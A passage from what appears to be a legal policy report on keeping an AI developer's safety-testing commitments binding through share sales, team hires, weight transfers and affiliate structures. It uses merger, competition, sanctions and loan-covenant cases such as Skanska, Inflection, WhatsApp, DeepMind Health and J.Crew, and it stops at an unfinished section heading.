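No single factor is decisive. In *Süzen* (1997), a case about a school's cleaning contract, the court added that where a business consists mainly of its workers, a new employer may take it over by hiring a major part of them, judged by numbers and skills.

Alder's share sale is not a transfer under this test, because the employer stays the same. The sale to Birch would probably fail too, because it moves a very valuable intangible asset but no staff and perhaps no customers. The team hire comes much closer on staff and similarity of activity, though the rival could object that the directive requires a legal transfer or merger and that the engineers resigned one by one. Even if the hire met the test, the directive would protect only the employees. The rival would have to preserve the engineers' pay and seniority, but Alder alone would still be bound by its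 promise to the investor.

EU competition law goes further, because the liability itself can move to the company that continues the business. The main recent case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019). Asphalt companies in Finland had run a cartel from 1994 to 2002. New owners bought the shares of three members, dissolved those companies and carried on their business. When the city of Vantaa sued the new owners for overcharges, they replied that the guilty companies had been separate legal persons and that the city should have made its claims when those companies were liquidated. Finnish law would have let the city overcome this defence only if someone had misused the corporate structure.

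The court held the new owners liable. EU competition rules apply to an "undertaking", an economic unit whatever its legal form, so a reorganised business that is economically identical to the old one remains liable for the old one's conduct. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise escape liability "by simply changing their identity through restructurings, sales or other legal or organisational ...". The city did not have to prove that the buyers knew about the cartel, which makes the rule stricter than *Golden State*. Fasoula (2019), in *Extending the Principle of Economic Continuity to Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, warns that buyers will need longer and more complex checks before they restructure a company.

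A similar rule for AI would help if, after Alder's share sale, the new owner dissolved Alder and carried on its work, because the owner would then answer for anything Alder had already done wrong. The rule would do little about Birch, since the companies in *Skanska* had ceased to exist and Alder has not. Like *Golden State*, *Skanska* also concerned compensation for a past violation, and Alder has kept its promise so far, so there is no violation to compensate.

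### How Inflection's team became an "enterprise"

The UK review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the closest any authority has come to applying a functional test to an AI team. Inflection had already signed the White House commitments. In May 2024, two months after losing almost all of its staff, it also signed the Seoul pledges in its own name, under new management.

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, shows that the deal included a larger line of credit from Microsoft to Inflection as well as the mass hiring, the non-exclusive licence and the waiver of claims. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and ownership of its technology, but for technical support it needed a transition agreement under which Microsoft lent back some of the engineers it had just hired.

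The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and the statute defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets" of the kind any company buys on the market. It said that the employees had resigned individually, that no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and that the licence only protected the new recruits from being sued for using what they knew. It also said that Inflection still controlled the future of its own products and that hiring people is an important part of a free labour market.

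The CMA applied a test from a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision about the ferry company SeaFrance. It considered whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by buying the same assets separately, and whether the extra benefit came from the assets having been used together before. It found that Microsoft had gained a team that could continue its work at once, with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working. Because AI products quickly become obsolete without people to develop them, the team alone could be an enterprise, and the licence strengthened the case. The CMA gave little weight to the individual resignations, noting that Microsoft had obtained the waiver first, as a condition of making the job offers.

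Weil, a law firm, notes that the CMA's guidance already allowed for a transfer of employees alone, but that the CMA had not considered a hire of this kind before. The finding has not been tested much since. The CMA only had to believe that there "is or may be" a merger, and it cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, so Microsoft had little reason to appeal.

The decision gave the CMA power to review the deal but did not make Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promises. Its reasoning can still help someone drafting a contract, because it identifies what a hired team brings with it. That reasoning would not help with the sale to Birch, which looks very much like a purchase of bare assets.

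### A successor definition for Alder

All these functional tests assume that a business leaves one company and continues in another. That makes them a poor fit for model weights, which Birch can use while Alder goes on using its own copy. A definition for Alder therefore needs to deal with the weights separately. One version, with "Covered Model" meaning a model above Alder's capability threshold, would be:

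> "Successor" means any person who
> (a) acquires control of Alder or survives a merger with it;
> (b) receives a copy of the weights of a Covered Model, except to store or run them for Alder; or
> (c) receives a licence to Alder's technology, or a waiver of Alder's claims over hiring, and employs at least half of the staff who built a Covered Model within twelve months before or after receiving the licence or waiver.

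The first part covers the share sale, the second covers Birch, and the third covers the team hire. "Control" would need its own definition, and a series of small transfers would need another rule.

The definition binds nobody by itself, so it has to sit inside a promise by Alder, for example:

> Alder will not transfer weights to, merge with, or grant a licence or waiver to any person unless that person has first agreed in writing with the Evaluator to follow the Testing Rule if it is or becomes a Successor.

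Bond contracts can similarly forbid a borrower to merge or sell its business unless the other company takes on the debt. The promise works because Birch needs the weights from Alder, and the rival needs a licence or a waiver. In a share sale, the shareholders are the sellers and Alder may not need to sign, so the shareholders would have to make the same promise themselves. The new owner should also agree not to have Alder repeal the rule. An insolvency court may be able to sell the weights free of prior claims, so even a well-drafted clause could fail.

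### The burden on hiring

The obvious objection is Microsoft's argument about the labour market. Engineers change jobs often, and a rule that attaches duties to a team makes each member more expensive to hire. A rival that had already hired 49% of Alder's developers might reject the next applicant only because that hire could trigger the duties. At a startup where six people built the model, hiring three of them would be enough. US labour law similarly gives a buyer a reason not to hire a predecessor's workers, since it can avoid their union that way.

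The third limb partly addresses this because it applies only where the new employer also gets a licence or a waiver. Ordinary recruitment involves neither, so an engineer can still leave for any company without that company owing anything to Alder's evaluator. Setting a minimum number of people, perhaps twenty, would protect small startups. However, the definition would not cover a rival that risked a trade secrets lawsuit and hired the whole team without asking Alder for anything.

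It is harder to decide which of the rival's models the testing rule should cover. If it covered all of them, one hiring deal could put a very large company under a small startup's promise. If it covered only Alder's old model, the rival could retire that model and have the team build a better one. A compromise would be to cover any model that uses Alder's technology or that the hired team leads within two years. But Inflection's former staff went to work on Copilot, which Microsoft already had, and in a case like that it would be hard to agree which models the team was leading.

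## Promises made when a company is acquired: WhatsApp and DeepMind Health

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows how a new owner can have an acquired company rewrite its promises. In February 2014, Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging service, which remained a separate company owned by Facebook.

### What WhatsApp promised

WhatsApp had attracted users partly by collecting little data about them. In its privacy policy, it promised not to share their personal information with other companies for marketing without their consent. After the deal was announced, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum assured users that nothing would change for them, and Facebook said that WhatsApp would keep its privacy commitments. But WhatsApp had also reserved the right in its policy to transfer users' information to an acquirer, without specifying whether the promise would still apply.

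In April 2014, before the deal closed, Jessica Rich, the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Facebook and WhatsApp about WhatsApp's privacy promises. According to the FTC, she wrote that WhatsApp "must continue to honor these promises to consumers" regardless of the acquisition. She warned that if it didn't, both companies could be violating section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, and Facebook might also be violating a 2012 order that had settled earlier privacy charges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014), treated the letter as a caution to every company involved in a merger.

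The letter was less protective than that title suggests. Rich (2014) told the companies to get users' affirmative consent before using existing data in ways that contradicted WhatsApp's earlier promises. For data collected in future, she only recommended letting users opt out, or at least telling them that they could leave. WhatsApp could therefore change its practices for new data fairly easily. The letter was also a warning from an official, and a penalty would require a commission case.

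### The 2016 change

In August 2016, 28 months after the letter, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to target advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising. WhatsApp said that messages would stay encrypted and that sharing would improve friend suggestions and help it fight spam.

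An opt-out matched Rich's recommendation for new data, but it is much harder to reconcile with her demand for affirmative consent, because WhatsApp already held its existing users' phone numbers. Two US privacy groups complained to the commission on this ground within days, but the commission has never brought a public case over the change.

The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, achieved more. In November 2016 Facebook agreed to pause its use of British WhatsApp users' data for advertising. In March 2018 WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share their personal data with Facebook until the sharing could comply with the EU's new data protection law. The commissioner did not need to prove that WhatsApp had broken a promise, because the law required a valid basis for the sharing in any case.

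### What the European fine punished

In May 2017, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect information during the merger review, not for the data sharing (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). In 2014, Facebook had told the Commission, both in its notification of the deal and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts to WhatsApp accounts automatically. The 2016 change relied on such matching. The Commission found that the technique had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

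Facebook replied that its errors were unintentional and had not affected the outcome of the review. The Commission agreed about the outcome and left the approval in place, because it had approved the merger for several reasons that did not depend on whether the accounts could be matched. According to Agence Europe, the European Consumer Organisation welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered the approval.

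The fine was far larger than the previous record for misleading information in a merger review, which was €50,000 according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The EU had since raised the maximum to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Facebook paid about half of that. But DW's *EU fines Facebook over 'misleading' WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports the fine as $120 million, which was only about 0.6% of the announced purchase price. Facebook also did not have to undo the change.

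The distinction between a false fact and a broken promise would also matter in the sale of Alder. If a regulator reviewing the sale asked whether the buyer could release the new model without the outside evaluator, a knowingly false answer might lead to a fine. But if the buyer truthfully said that it intended to keep the testing rule and changed its mind two years later, the same offence would be very hard to prove.

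### The Indian cases

Indian users also challenged the 2016 change. The Delhi High Court upheld the new policy with a few restrictions, and Legally India's *WhatsApp-Facebook Data Sharing* describes how five Supreme Court judges heard the users' appeal in 2017. In February 2026 a lawyer for Meta, formerly Facebook, told the court that a five-judge bench was still examining WhatsApp's privacy policy.

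A separate competition case about a later policy has gone further. In 2021 WhatsApp asked Indian users to accept wider data sharing as a condition of using the service. In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India found that this abused WhatsApp's dominant position. It fined Meta 213.14 crore rupees (about $25 million) and barred WhatsApp from sharing data with Meta for advertising for five years.

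An appeal tribunal upheld the fine on 4 November 2025 but lifted the five-year ban, as reported in Outlook India's *Top Court To Hear Meta, WhatsApp Pleas On CCI Fine*. The tribunal later clarified that its requirements on user consent covered data sharing for any purpose outside WhatsApp, including advertising. Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the Supreme Court against the fine, and the regulator appealed because sharing for advertising could continue.

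At a hearing on 3 February 2026 the companies said that messages were encrypted and that users could opt out. The chief justice asked, "What is the choice?", saying that WhatsApp had "a complete monopoly", according to The News Minute's *‘Decent way of theft’*. Later that month the companies dropped their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and agreed to comply by 16 March, but denied that they had broken any law. BestMediaInfo's *SC directs Meta, WhatsApp to file compliance affidavit; dismisses stay applications* reports that they kept their right to contest the main appeal, which the court had yet to decide.

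If the tribunal's directions survive, competition law will have given Indian users some control over the data sharing almost a decade after it began. That law applied because WhatsApp was dominant. Alder could not count on it, since a small developer may break its testing promise without dominating any market.

### DeepMind Health and the Royal Free

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, before DeepMind began working with British hospitals. DeepMind's promises were therefore meant to reassure patients about its existing owner.

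In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of public hospitals, agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to develop and test Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the agreement in April 2016.

In response to the criticism that followed, DeepMind said it would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. It also set up an independent review panel of unpaid public figures, chaired by former MP Julian Huppert, to examine its health work and publish annual reports.

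The promise about linking had some legal support. DeepMind handled the records on behalf of the hospitals, and both data protection law and its contracts restricted what it could do with them. If DeepMind had fed the records into Google's advertising systems, the hospitals and the Information Commissioner could have acted, although patients had no contract with DeepMind. The panel had much weaker protection because DeepMind had created it voluntarily and was free to close it.

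In July 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records. The trust had not told patients enough, and they could not reasonably have expected hospitals to use their records to test an app. The finding was against the trust because it legally controlled the data. The commissioner imposed no fine, but the trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the arrangement and commission an outside audit. The trust continued to use Streams.

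The Royal Free accepted the findings and defended the app as a benefit to patients. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were, and that it had thought too much about clinicians and too little about the public. The decision came almost two years after the agreement and dealt with the original transfer of records, so it did not test the promise to keep them separate from Google.

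### The move into Google

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. For Alder, the nearest equivalent would be moving staff and code to a sister company. DeepMind said that the hospitals would keep control of their data, which would remain separate from Google's products. It also decided to close the review panel, which had lasted a little over two years, because it said a body designed for a British company did not suit a global one.

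Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise. Whether she was right depends on what "linked" means. If DeepMind promised only that nobody would combine medical records with Google's profiles of its users, there is no public evidence that anyone did. If it promised patients that Google would have nothing to do with their records, the move broke that promise, because Streams became a Google product that contained patient data. Most patients would probably have understood the promise in the second sense, though the first is easier for a company to defend.

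The hospital contracts gave more protection than either public promise. Google needed each hospital trust's consent to take over its contract with DeepMind. By September 2019 most trusts, including the Royal Free, had signed with Google, but Yeovil District Hospital declined. Each hospital could refuse, although refusing would have been hard for one that already relied on the app. If the contracts had also required the review panel to continue, Google would have needed every hospital's agreement to end it. Alder could protect its outside evaluator in the same way, by writing the evaluator's role into its contracts with large customers.

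Google announced in 2021 that it would shut Streams down, and nobody revived the panel. That year Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, began a legal claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He later replaced it with a claim for misuse of private information. The claim concerned the original use of the records, not the move into Google.

Prismall brought the claim as a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone who has the same interest. The High Court rejected it in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Nine years after the agreement, the case had produced no compensation. Because the action had to succeed for every member of the group, the judges considered only what all 1.6 million had in common. Some patients' records contained little private information, or information they had already made public,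 so the shared claim was too weak to go to trial. Individual patients might have had stronger claims, but few people would pay for a High Court case over one hospital record.

### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In a blog post, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that "Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." These promises are about access and competition, not safety, but a buyer could promise to keep a safety policy in much the same way.

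Nvidia also put much of this into a filing with the US securities regulator. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* quotes Nvidia's commitment to keep the platform open "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices". Users will still be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks the promises, notes that the filing leaves out the pledge not to require Nvidia's computing.

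The filing creates no contract with developers and at most supports a securities claim by investors. According to secwatch.observer's automated summary, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia made the disclosure under "Other Events". Companies use that heading for news they choose to report.

A covenant in the merger agreement would be stronger in theory. But Nvidia will own Hugging Face once the deal closes, so someone else, such as a foundation representing the platform's users, would need the right to enforce it.

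The wording is also narrower than it first appears. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own chips while still supporting rivals' hardware and without requiring anyone to use Nvidia's. The blog post also doesn't set a minimum period for the promise or mention a later sale of Hugging Face.

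Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's (2026) *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Huang resigned in November 2026, according to *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Hindustan Times). The company's published statement remains in place after his departure, but his successor will decide how to interpret it.

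The department's inquiry may be the best chance to make the promise enforceable. If the department sued to block the deal and then settled, it could ask for the promise to be written into a court order, and Nvidia would risk contempt of court by breaking it. The order would need to specify whether "open" includes equal performance on rival chips, because Nvidia will have little reason to agree to that after the deal closes.

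## Affiliates: ownership percentages and tests of control

Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, so the two companies will clearly belong to one group once the deal closes. Partial ownership is harder to classify. In one of Alder's restructurings, a joint venture in which Alder holds 49% trains the next model. Suppose Alder had promised that "Alder and its affiliates" would wait for the outside evaluator, and the venture then released its model without waiting. Whether Alder broke its promise would depend on what "affiliate" meant.

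Lawyers define "affiliate" in two main ways. Under a fixed test, a company belongs to the group if the group's shareholding in it reaches a set percentage. Under a control test, it belongs if someone in the group has the power to direct its decisions, through shares or by other means.

### The 50 percent rule

The best-known fixed test in US law comes from sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists blocked persons, meaning people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. A blocked person could try to escape the sanctions by trading through an unlisted company. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the 50 percent rule is meant to prevent this. Under the rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it "in the aggregate, directly or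 indirectly".

"In the aggregate" means the stakes are added together. If one blocked person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the company is blocked because together they own 55%. The two owners need not be working together, and OFAC adds their stakes even if it blocked them under different sanctions programmes. OFAC adopted this approach in August 2014, reversing its earlier guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. Before that, several blocked persons could own a company between them without its being blocked.

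The rule tests indirect ownership one link at a time. Suppose a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. A is blocked because a blocked person owns half of it. A's whole 50% stake in B then counts as a blocked holding, so B is blocked too, even though the person's economic interest in B is only 25%. If B owned half of a further company, that company would also be blocked, at an economic interest of 12.5%.

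The same economic interest can lead to the opposite result. Suppose the blocked person instead owns 25% of C and 25% of D, which each own half of E. The person's interest in E is again 25% (an eighth through C and an eighth through D), but E is not blocked because the person's stakes in C and D are both below the threshold. A company is also not blocked if one blocked person owns 49% of it directly and nobody else on the list has a share.

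These results make more sense if the percentage is a rough proxy for power. Someone who owns half of A can usually stop A from acting against their wishes, including in how it uses its shares in B. Someone who owns a quarter of C has much less influence over how C uses its half of E. Anyone with the ownership records can apply this proxy in a few minutes.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department adopted a similar test for exports in September 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. Before then, the restrictions covered the named companies and their branches but not "legally distinct" subsidiaries, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary to place its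 orders.

The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies, even if it comes from the smaller owner. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), exporters who know that a listed party owns part of a customer, but don't know how much, must find out or apply for a licence. Without this duty, a customer could avoid a percentage test by keeping its ownership unclear.

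The rule still has two large gaps. It doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats or management rights without owning half of it. It also excludes US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party.

The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, as part of a truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. In November 2026 the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, and the older "legally distinct" standard applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the bureau has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it.

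The rule was in force for six weeks, which is too short to measure its effect. China was willing to trade something valuable to have it suspended, which suggests that both governments expected it to matter. The episode also shows that a government can suspend an affiliates rule for reasons unrelated to how well it works, which is one argument for also defining affiliates in a private contract.

### Anthropic's bar on customers

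Anthropic added an ownership test to its terms of service a few weeks before the Commerce Department acted. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from those places had continued to use its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic was concerned that their home governments could compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It was also concerned that the companies could use its models to improve their own through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

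The new terms excluded companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A venture split equally between a Chinese company and a French one would meet the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that the bar applied more generally to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from such regions, and gave majority ownership as an included case.

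An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in the same report, called the change the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He thought its immediate commercial effect might be modest because Chinese groups had already been choosing local models.

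Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October, took effect on 12 November and mostly clarified existing rules. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that Anthropic also clarified its regional restrictions, which cover certain entities "majority-owned or controlled" from unsupported regions. The French and Chinese venture could now be excluded if the Chinese partner controlled it.

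Little public evidence shows how well Anthropic enforces the ownership test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes identity checks with inconsistent results, in which some users with Chinese passports kept their accounts and others lost them. Those checks concern individuals, and a passport does not show who owns its holder's employer. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many accounts it had closed.

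### The power to direct decisions

US securities law tests for control without setting an ownership percentage. Under Rule 405 of the Securities Act, control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, are controlled by it, or are controlled by the same party. SB 53 defines affiliates in much the same way, and OpenAI's agreements refer to "controlled affiliates".

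A test of control can give a different answer from an ownership percentage. A shareholder with 20% may control a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote, while one with 51% may not if a contract gives the important decisions to the minority. But companies often can't be sure who has control until a regulator or court decides, so securities lawyers tend to be cautious about any investor with a board seat and about 10% of the votes.

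Banking regulators have tried to make their test of control more predictable. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, an investor that controls a bank becomes subject to supervision and limits on its other business. An investor has control if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares or can elect most of the board. Below 25%, the Federal Reserve can still find that an investor has a "controlling influence". For years, much of its thinking was scattered across individual decisions and staff advice. In 2020 it adopted a rule setting out, in tiers, which combinations of votes and other ties lead it to presume control.

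An investor with at least 5% of the votes is presumptively in control if its representatives fill a quarter or more of the board seats. Business ties can also trigger the presumption, and the permitted amount shrinks as the shareholding grows:

| Investor's share of votes | Business with the investor that triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% or more of the company's revenue or expenses |
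| 10% to just under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% or more |

The rule also deals with shared executives and with contracts that restrict what management can do. An investor can rebut the presumption by showing that it has no controlling influence.

The tiers reflect the sensible idea that ties which look harmless separately can add up to control. A bank can buy software from a company that owns none of its shares and stay independent. If the supplier held 15% of the bank's votes, the bank's managers would have more reason to do what the supplier wanted.

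### Alder's venture and its computing supplier

Alder's 49% venture falls outside any test set at 50%. If Alder originally held 51%, it could remove the venture from the definition by selling 2% to its partner, and still supply all the code and staff. Under the Federal Reserve's approach, a 49% stake would be enough to establish control because it exceeds 25%.

Under the securities test, whether Alder controls the venture would depend on the venture's agreements. If Alder appoints the chief executive and its partner mainly provides money, Alder probably has control. If the partner appoints most of the directors and Alder can only veto certain decisions, Alder probably doesn't have control, because being able to block decisions doesn't usually count as the power to direct the venture. EU merger law is broader and treats a veto over a venture's budget or senior appointments as a form of joint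 control.

Suppose a cloud company, Cedar, owns 12% of Alder's voting shares, holds one of its seven board seats, and supplies most of its computing. Alder spends 60% of its budget on Cedar's services. A 50% or 25% ownership test would treat the two as unrelated. But the Federal Reserve's rule would presume that Cedar controls Alder, because it limits business ties to 5% of expenses for an investor with 12% of the votes.

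Cedar could avoid that presumption by selling shares until it held just under 5%, but it could still threaten Alder's next training run by withdrawing its computing. The tiers were written for banks, which rarely depend on one shareholder for most of what they need to operate. A version for AI developers should probably have no minimum shareholding when one supplier provides most of the developer's computing.

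The securities test has no such minimum, but Cedar's position under it would be uncertain because many companies depend on a supplier that doesn't control them. A right to approve Alder's training runs or release dates would be much stronger evidence of control than the size of the bill.

However, calling Cedar an affiliate would not make it follow Alder's testing rule. Alder can promise to make a company it controls follow the rule, but it cannot force a sister company or a company that controls it to do so. For those companies, Alder needs to make a second promise, like the one suggested for Birch, not to supply them with models, code or staff until they have agreed to the rule. A definition that included them without this second promise could put Alder in breach for something it could not prevent.

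### J.Crew's trademarks

A definition can also fail when ownership and control are clear. The US clothing chain J.Crew owed about $1.5 billion on a term loan secured partly by its brand. As is common in such loans, the agreement divided J.Crew's subsidiaries into "restricted" ones, which had to follow the loan's covenants, and "unrestricted" ones, which did not, even if J.Crew wholly owned them. Lenders accept this so that a borrower can start a new, separately financed venture without asking their permission for every step.

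In December 2016 J.Crew used the arrangement to move about 72% of its interest in its trademarks, a share it valued at $250 million, beyond the lenders' reach. It first transferred that share to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands that had not guaranteed the loan. The contract limited such transfers, but J.Crew combined two allowances, of $150 million and $100 million, to cover the full $250 million. Another clause, which lawyers came to call the "trap door", let that subsidiary pass on what it had received to unrestricted subsidiaries without a further limit.

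The unrestricted subsidiaries could then use the trademarks to support new debt, and J.Crew did this in a 2017 exchange with its parent company's creditors. Some of the original lenders sued, but most accepted amended terms that year. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020. The group had owned every company in the chain throughout, and its shops had kept selling clothes under the same name. The Cayman company and its subsidiaries would have been affiliates under either a 50% test or a control test, but the contract let J.Crew choose which affiliates counted.

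Lenders responded with clauses known as J.Crew blockers. The simplest version forbids the borrower to transfer important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. A stronger one forbids any unrestricted subsidiary to own such property or hold an exclusive licence to it, regardless of how it obtained the rights. It also stops the borrower from reclassifying as unrestricted a subsidiary that already owns the property. Blockers vary, and one that covers only "material" intellectual property leaves room for argument about which property qualifies.

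Blockers also tend to address only the previous manoeuvre. In 2018 the pet supplies retailer PetSmart moved shares in its online business, Chewy, instead of trademarks. It gave 20% of Chewy to its own parent and 16.5% to an unrestricted subsidiary, and kept 63.5%. PetSmart's loan required guarantees only from wholly owned subsidiaries, so PetSmart claimed that Chewy's guarantee had ended, even though it still held a clear majority. The lenders disputed this before agreeing to new terms in 2019.

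If Alder's safety policy applied to "Alder and its designated subsidiaries", Alder could copy J.Crew by leaving the subsidiary with the riskiest model off the list. A blocker for Alder would have to be stricter than a lender's about non-exclusive licences. Lenders worry mainly about exclusive licences, because a non-exclusive one leaves the borrower with property it can still use and sell. For a safety commitment, a non-exclusive licence is just as serious, because a second company with a copy of the weights can release the model too.

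A blocker would also fail to cover the joint venture if it protected only existing property. J.Crew moved trademarks that were already valuable, but Alder's venture will train a new model, so Alder might never transfer any weights to it. The clause has to cover the code, staff and computing that make the next model possible.

### Predictability and evasion

Fixed tests suit people who must make many decisions quickly. A bank or an exporter may have thousands of customers, and its staff can't examine each one's shareholder agreements. Banks and exporters also need to know in advance what is lawful, because a breach can lead to heavy penalties.

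Predictability also helps evaders, because they know exactly how many shares to sell. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a similar manoeuvre in a tax case, *Deans Knight* (2023), in which an investor obtained much of the power of a majority owner without buying a majority of the votes. The Treasury itself looked beyond the percentage in January 2019, when it lifted sanctions on the energy and metals group En+. Oleg Deripaska, a blocked businessman, had cut his stake from about 70% to below 45%, which was already under the 50% threshold, but the Treasury also insisted on a mostly independent board and restrictions on his voting rights.

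More recently OFAC has weakened the 50% line as a safe harbour. In guidance on sham transactions published on 31 March 2026, it told companies to look "beyond legal formalities to underlying practical and economic realities". The law firm Jenner & Block describes the 50 percent rule as now "a floor, not a ceiling". Another firm, Davis Polk, connects the guidance to enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US trust. OFAC had treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although that person's ownership interest was below 50%. Davis Polk considers this approach in tension with the 50 percent rule. A company that finds 40% blocked ownership can no longer be confident that it is safe.

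The Federal Reserve's hybrid test seems better for AI developers than the Treasury's. Both combine a numerical threshold with a broader inquiry, but the Federal Reserve states in advance which ties matter and the limit for each. The Treasury's approach is harder to evade, because nobody can design a transaction around an unstated limit, but it also leaves honest companies unsure where the limit is.

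The case for a control test is stronger for AI developers than for exporters. There are few frontier developers, and each has few enough affiliates and large investors to examine individually. Wrongly excluding the joint venture is also worse than wrongly including it. If excluded, it may release a dangerous model that nobody outside has tested, whereas if included, it pays for an outside evaluation and perhaps waits a few weeks. However, partners may refuse to work with Alder if a small investment could bring their whole business under Alder's promise.

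A hybrid definition for Alder could read:

> "Affiliate" means any company
> (a) in which Alder, its parent and the companies they control together hold 25% or more of the votes or the equity;
> (b) whose management any of them can direct, by contract or otherwise; or
> (c) that trains a Covered Model with code, staff or computing that any of them supplies.
> Alder may not exclude a company from this definition by designation.

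The accompanying promise would require Alder to make the affiliates it controls follow the testing rule. It would also bar Alder from supplying any other affiliate with weights, code, staff or computing for a Covered Model until that affiliate had agreed in writing to follow the rule.

The first limb covers the 49% venture regardless of who runs it. It counts holdings only through companies that Alder or its parent controls, because the Treasury's method would cover too many companies at a lower threshold. If every 25% stake counted in full at the next link in the ownership chain, a company two steps away could be an affiliate even if Alder's economic interest in it was only 6.25%.

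The second limb covers a venture in which Alder cuts its stake to 24% but keeps the right to appoint the chief executive. The third limb would still apply if Alder sold all its shares and only lent the venture its engineers. Alder's partner doesn't have to test unrelated models, because the third limb covers only a company that trains a Covered Model with Alder's help.

Cedar is outside this definition unless it starts training such a model with Alder's code or staff. That is probably right, because the main danger from Cedar is its influence over Alder's decisions, and making Cedar test its other models would not reduce that danger.

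Someone must also be able to check the facts. A share register might show the 49%, but not a side agreement about who appoints the chief executive or a loan of forty engineers. The Federal Reserve can demand records of such arrangements from the banks it supervises. An investor relying on Alder's contract would need an express right to see them, and would have to negotiate it before the venture began.

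## Change-of-control triggers

After a share sale, Alder is still bound by its testing promise, but a new owner decides who runs the company. A change-of-control trigger is a contract term that attaches a consequence to the sale itself.

A trigger has three parts: an event, a consequence, and someone who can waive the consequence. In a typical bond, if someone buys more than half of the company's voting shares, bondholders can demand early repayment, and only they can waive that right. A buyer who wants to avoid a trigger can therefore stop just short of the event, accept the consequence, or pay for a waiver.

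### The poison put

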